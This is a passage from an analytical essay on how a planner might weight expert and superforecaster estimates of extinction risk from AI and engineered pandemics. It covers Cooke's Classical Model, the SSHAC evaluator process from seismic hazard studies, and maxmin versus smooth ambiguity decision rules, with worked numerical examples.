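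Cooke's approach is hardest to defend when no test question resembles the target, and no question with a known answer closely resembles an AI takeover or human extinction. Colson and Cooke accept that critics will reject the weights if they don't believe the test questions indicate relevant ability. They also share Morgan's doubts about outcomes that depend on human behavior. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the method as "fairly demanding". Panels that the World Health Organization questioned remotely did worse than the panels in the 33 studies, most of which met in person, and the big surveys of AI researchers are both remote and brief.

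The method can still help with individual steps. Analysts could test virologists on how often laboratory procedures fail, alignment researchers on how often a training method removes a bad behavior, and superforecasters on both. The test questions should be about separate events, unlike the twelve that forecasters answered, which were all about one laboratory trial by Active Site.

The tournament did not score participants by Cooke's method, so it allows only a rough version of the calculation. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions, which suggests weighting them roughly equally. This gives an average probability of 1.7% for extinction from AI. If the planner counted only the questions on AI progress and gave the experts three times the superforecasters' weight, the average would be 2.3%. Both averages justify buying the measure that is worth its price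 at probabilities above 1%.

Cooke's model alone doesn't give a set of priors, because its average is a single probability. In 13 of the 33 studies, the usual version of the method gave one expert all the weight. A planner who wants a range could calculate the weights several times, leaving out different test questions each time, and use the resulting weights as the set Λ in the theorem by Crès and colleagues.

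### Evaluators who listen before they judge

Earthquake specialists faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when two large studies asked experts to estimate the danger to nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States and got significantly different results. The US government and the electricity industry sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which recommended a better procedure in 1997. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes the current version.

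The main idea is to separate the people who supply knowledge from the people who judge it. Resource experts present data impartially and describe its flaws. Proponent experts argue for a particular model and defend it against questions. A small team of evaluators hears from both groups, decides which models are defensible, and builds a probability distribution that covers them. An independent panel of reviewers follows the work throughout and, at the end, reports whether the team considered all the relevant evidence and justified its choices.

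The more thorough studies build the range over three workshops. At the first, participants identify the important questions and available data. At the second, the proponents debate, and at the third, the reviewers challenge the evaluators' draft. Someone who has developed a model can still be an evaluator, but must be willing to criticize it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that some experts have proposed dropping their own models.

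The evaluators aim for what the guidelines call the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. Evaluators should remove a view they consider indefensible instead of keeping it at a low weight to be inclusive. This would matter even more to a planner who uses the maxmin rule, because an extreme estimate with a weight of 0.1% can decide the outcome as easily as one with a weight of 50%.

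Seismic studies also divide the chain of events between specialists. One team estimates where earthquakes will start and how large and frequent they will be, and another estimates how strongly the ground will shake at the site. People planning a study of AI takeover or an engineered pandemic could also appoint a team for each step. They could borrow a precaution against anchoring too. Early in a seismic study, analysts can show evaluators which assumptions matter most without showing them the level of danger, so that nobody adjusts a model to reach a familiar total. Carlsmith fitted the three-premise version of his argument to his earlier result, which shows why this would help.

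Evaluators can hear from specialists and still judge badly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission states that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the right range, so it relies on the quality of the process and the reviewers' endorsement. The planner must also choose the evaluators, which raises the problem of the selection rule again. A team studying AI takeover would mostly hear arguments, whereas seismologists can draw on records of many earthquakes. The guidelines say there is too little experience to write detailed instructions even for other natural hazards, such as floods.

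SSHAC's supporters could reply that nobody can test the other procedures on a catastrophe either, and that SSHAC at least leaves a record of why the evaluators kept or removed each view. Critics can then challenge a particular reason instead of an unexplained number. The process also doesn't require proponents to agree, because evaluators can describe a disagreement accurately without resolving it. This helps with AI risk, where long debates have changed few minds. A planner worried about the evaluators' judgment could also choose them partly by their scores on Cooke's test questions.

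### Choosing between two risks

Some decisions reduce one risk but increase another. Suppose that delaying advanced AI would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, but that going ahead would speed up vaccines and disease detection enough to halve the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic. These effects are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them. If the AI risk is a and the pandemic risk is b, the total is about 0.9a + b with a delay and a + 0.5b without one. Delay gives the lower total if the AI risk is more than five times the pandemic risk.

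| Source of the estimates | AI risk | Pandemic risk | Total with delay | Total without delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.39% | Delay |
| Specialists in the tournament | 3% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.5% | No delay |
| Safety leaders on AI, tournament specialists on pandemics | 25% | 1% | 23.5% | 25.5% | Delay |

The superforecasters, who are least worried about AI, favor the delay, while the more worried specialists oppose it. The choice depends on the ratio between the risks, which is 38 for the superforecasters and 3 for the specialists. Under the maxmin rule, a panel of both groups would choose no delay, because the specialists' figures are the worst case for either option. Adding the third pair of figures would reverse the choice again.

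That third pair is the least trustworthy. The safety leaders' 25% covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, from any cause, while the 1% covers only extinction from engineered pathogens. The earlier conversion, based on Greenblatt's guess, turns the 25% into about a 6% chance of extinction from AI. The totals would then be nearly equal, at 6.6% with a delay and 6.75% without. A planner who considers disempowerment as bad as extinction could keep the 25%, but would need a pandemic estimate that also includes disempowerment.

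The first figure also comes from people invited to a summit, and the second from people chosen for their credentials. For pandemics, the closest equivalent to the summit's attendees may be the participants in the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, whose median estimate for extinction from an engineered pandemic was 2%. Together with 6% for AI, that figure favors no delay. This comparison is also rough, because the conference took place eighteen years before the summit.

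A planner should use the same rule to select forecasters for both risks. Part of the gap between the tournament's specialists and superforecasters may reflect their general outlook on danger. If the planner takes the AI figure from specialists and the pandemic figure from superforecasters, AI looks 300 times as dangerous as pandemics. With the sources swapped, pandemics look almost three times as dangerous as AI. Using one rule doesn't remove a group's bias, but it keeps differences between the groups from distorting the comparison of the risks.

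The planner can apply the same rule to both risks even when one field has better experts available. Changing the rule for one risk would hide a weakness in the expert evidence instead of correcting it. The tournament's 1% for pandemics, for example, comes from only seven people. The planner can widen the range for pandemics or recruit more biorisk experts under the same rule.

The planner should also keep each group's two estimates together. Suppose group X puts the AI risk at 10% and the pandemic risk at 0.1%, while group Y puts them at 2% and 4%. If the planner keeps the pairs together, the worst total is 9.1% with a delay and about 10% without, so delay is better under the maxmin rule. If the planner instead combines the highest figure for each risk, which neither group believes, the totals are 13% with a delay and 12% without, so no delay is better.

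### Making weights count

Under the maxmin rule, a group's weight has no effect once its estimate is in the set. The smooth ambiguity model, which the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, uses all the estimates. The planner calculates the expected value of an option under each group's estimate, transforms each result with a curve φ that makes bad results count more than proportionally, and takes the weighted average:

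V(f) = w₁φ(EU₁(f)) + w₂φ(EU₂(f)) + …

Here EU₁(f) is the expected value of option f according to group 1, and w₁ is that group's weight. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as averaging the groups' probabilities. The more sharply φ bends, the closer the rule comes to maxmin.

One simple method is to square each group's expected loss and prefer the option with the lower weighted average. For the measure that is worth taking if the risk is above 1%, the squared losses under the AI experts' 3% are 9 without it and 7.84 with it. Under the superforecasters' 0.38%, they are 0.144 and 0.195. This method favors the measure if the AI experts have more than about 4% of the weight. The same method applies to the choice about delaying AI, using the two tournament groups.

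| Rule | AI experts' weight needed to buy the measure | Specialists' weight needed to reject the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 24% | 14% |
| Smooth, with squared losses | 4% | 2% |
| Maxmin | Any, once they are on the panel | Any, once they are on the panel |

With squared losses, the extremes no longer decide everything, and a group with a middling or low estimate can affect the result. Suppose the planner gives every group equal weight, and one group puts the risk at 3% while all the others put it at 0.38%. Under the maxmin rule, the planner buys the measure however many groups give the lower estimate. With squared losses, the planner stops buying it once 23 groups do. Splitting one discipline into several groups would therefore give it more influence under squared losses.

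Squaring the losses is an arbitrary choice. Cubing them would give the alarmed group more influence, and the experts' answers can't determine which curve is right, because the curve reflects how much the planner dislikes uncertainty. A planner who wants to use the rule openly should publish the curve and the weights, and show how far each would have to move to change the decision.

The 2012 paper *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* attaches a weight to each probability in the set and updates the weights as evidence arrives, so that probabilities that predicted events better gain weight. The method is most natural when a stable process generates the observations, which is doubtful for AI progress. Still, a planner could update the weights of the tournament groups in the same way. Suppose the planner first gave the AI experts 20% of the weight, then tripled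 their odds because they had forecast AI progress better. Their weight would rise to about 43%. If the planner averaged the groups' probabilities using these weights, they would reject the measure before the update and buy it afterwards.
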